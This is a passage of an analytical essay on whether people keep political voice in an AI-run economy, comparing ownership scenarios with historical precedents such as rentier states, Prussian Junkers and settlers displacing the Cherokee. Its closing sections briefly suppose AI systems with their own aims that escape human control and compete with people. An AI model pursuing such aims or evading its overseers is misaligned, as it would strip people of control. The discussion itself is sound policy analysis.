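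The main mechanism does not depend on conquest. Kulveit and colleagues stress that nobody has to scheme. Companies resist regulation to protect their profits, governments compete for military and economic advantage, and individuals use whatever AI is useful to them. The Sulawesi highlanders Li studied also lost their land without being conquered. People may resist less when nobody has done anything obviously wrong.

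Property is a much weaker starting advantage than votes because most people have little of it. Growiec and colleagues cite American figures for the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and more than 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They expect ownership of AI to be even more concentrated, because training the best models costs so much that a handful of companies dominate the market.

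### AI as an adviser

Javanese villagers could not use a sugar factory to understand the land tax or appeal against it, but people can use AI for both, and they already use it against officials. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 cases from 11 countries in which an official or another credible source linked a surge in demands on the state to AI. Some German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, largely attribute a 55 per cent rise in cases in 2025 to claims written with AI. In almost all of the 84 cases, people used a chatbot to write the text and did everything else themselves.

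Schmitz and colleagues cannot say how much of each surge AI caused, but the surges are encouraging because complicated forms had kept people from claiming what the law already promised them. The same cases show that officials might respond by charging a fee, which is the quickest remedy but also deters people who have a good claim and little money. Officials may also learn to ignore public comments once anyone can produce a thousand of them. And being able to appeal under existing law doesn't give people a say in what the law should be.

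The help a citizen gets from an AI adviser depends partly on whom the adviser serves. Ryan and colleagues tested Chinese language models with 200 images and found that they censor politically sensitive pictures as well as text. Such a model may give a citizen excellent help with a question about a benefit but probably won't explain how to organise a protest.

### Generosity at low cost

Rich countries could afford to subsidise farmers because there were few of them. Poor countries had too many peasants to subsidise, so they taxed them instead. An AI-run economy might be able to support almost everyone, because the payments would be a much smaller share of output. Suppose output per person is 100 and the government gives everyone 20. The payments equal a fifth of output. If AI raises output per person to 1,000, the same payments equal only a fiftieth.

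This is probably the best reason to expect people to live comfortably, but we can infer little from it about their political voice. Kulveit and colleagues argue that transfers only shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens who once paid for the government would depend on it, so the government would have economic leverage over them. Alaska's legislators cut a popular dividend even though every adult recipient could vote.

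The output may also be in another country. Carvalho explains how a foreign AI company could avoid tax where its customers live. Suppose its local subsidiary earns 100 from them and spends 20 on local costs. The company's office in a tax haven then charges the subsidiary 75 to use its software, which leaves a profit of 5 to tax. If AI has also put many local people out of work, the government loses their income tax just as more people need help. Such a country would be more like the host of a foreign-owned mine than like Norway.

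### Is the AI-run sector an actor with interests?

Comparing an AI-run economy with settlers or a ruling party assumes that the economy can have goals and act on them. Settlers shared an interest in land, and the Communist Party had leaders who could give orders. An economic sector consists of many firms, machines and owners whose interests often conflict. Even South Africa's gold mines had to set up the Chamber of Mines before they could hold wages down together, and the cocoa firms needed a written agreement. Which precedents fit therefore depends on who controls the AI.

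| Who controls the AI | Closest precedents | Where the precedents fail |
|---|---|---|
| A few people | Lewis's planters, Gulf rulers, foreign-owned mines | The owners may need neither workers nor soldiers |
| The public, through the state | Norway, Alaska, Botswana | Citizens may have no wages to tax |
| Many people, through their own shares | Prussia's Junkers, who owned their estates | The Junkers were a small elite with military posts |
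| AI systems with their own aims | The Cherokee and other peoples whom settlers displaced | Settlers were human and came from outside |

If a few people own the AI-run economy, they are still citizens who live under laws and can be arrested. They also compete, which can help everyone else, as rivalry between English and French traders once helped Native hunters. Carvalho thinks the urgent question is who controls the people who control the AI. Lewis's planters are a good precedent for how such owners might lobby, but not for their goals, because owners who hire nobody would mainly want low taxes, land, energy and freedom from regulation.

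Cheap AI that anyone could run would weaken these owners. Carvalho thinks such AI became more likely in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model that apparently cost little to train. But companies that build popular services on the models could still become very powerful.

A government can also control the owners without giving citizens any voice, as China's did when it halted Jack Ma's share sale.

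**Broad or public ownership.** A state that owned the AI, or taxed most of its profits, would be a kind of rentier state. Citizens of today's democracies would already have the vote when the money arrived, as people did in Norway, Alaska and Botswana. But Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because its government still relies on taxpayers.

Growiec and colleagues recommend that everyone own a stake in physical capital. A government could end a basic income of the same size much as Japan ended the samurai's stipends. Shares would be more secure, like the Junkers' estates, provided that the courts protected small shareholders and people did not sell their shares when short of money, as many samurai sold their bonds. Even so, owning a tiny part of a company gives a person almost no say in how managers run it.

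**AI with its own aims.** The AI-run sector would itself be an actor, as the settlers were, only if AI systems had their own aims. History helps least in this case. The equations of Growiec and colleagues treat foreign owners and autonomous AI systems alike, but foreign owners have governments and fellow citizens who can put pressure on them. American unions helped end the law that bound South African miners to their contracts, and a British commission helped negotiate the cocoa truce. AI systems that had escaped human control would have no public at home to put pressure on them.

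Settlers also disagreed among themselves, as the narrow vote for the Indian Removal Act shows. Copies of a single AI system might disagree much less. On the other hand, settlers arrived with guns and the support of a state, while AI systems start out on computers that people own and can switch off. The Cherokee's history is a warning about living beside a stronger group that wants the same land, but it isn't evidence about whether AI systems would compete with people for land or whether engineers can build systems that wouldn't.
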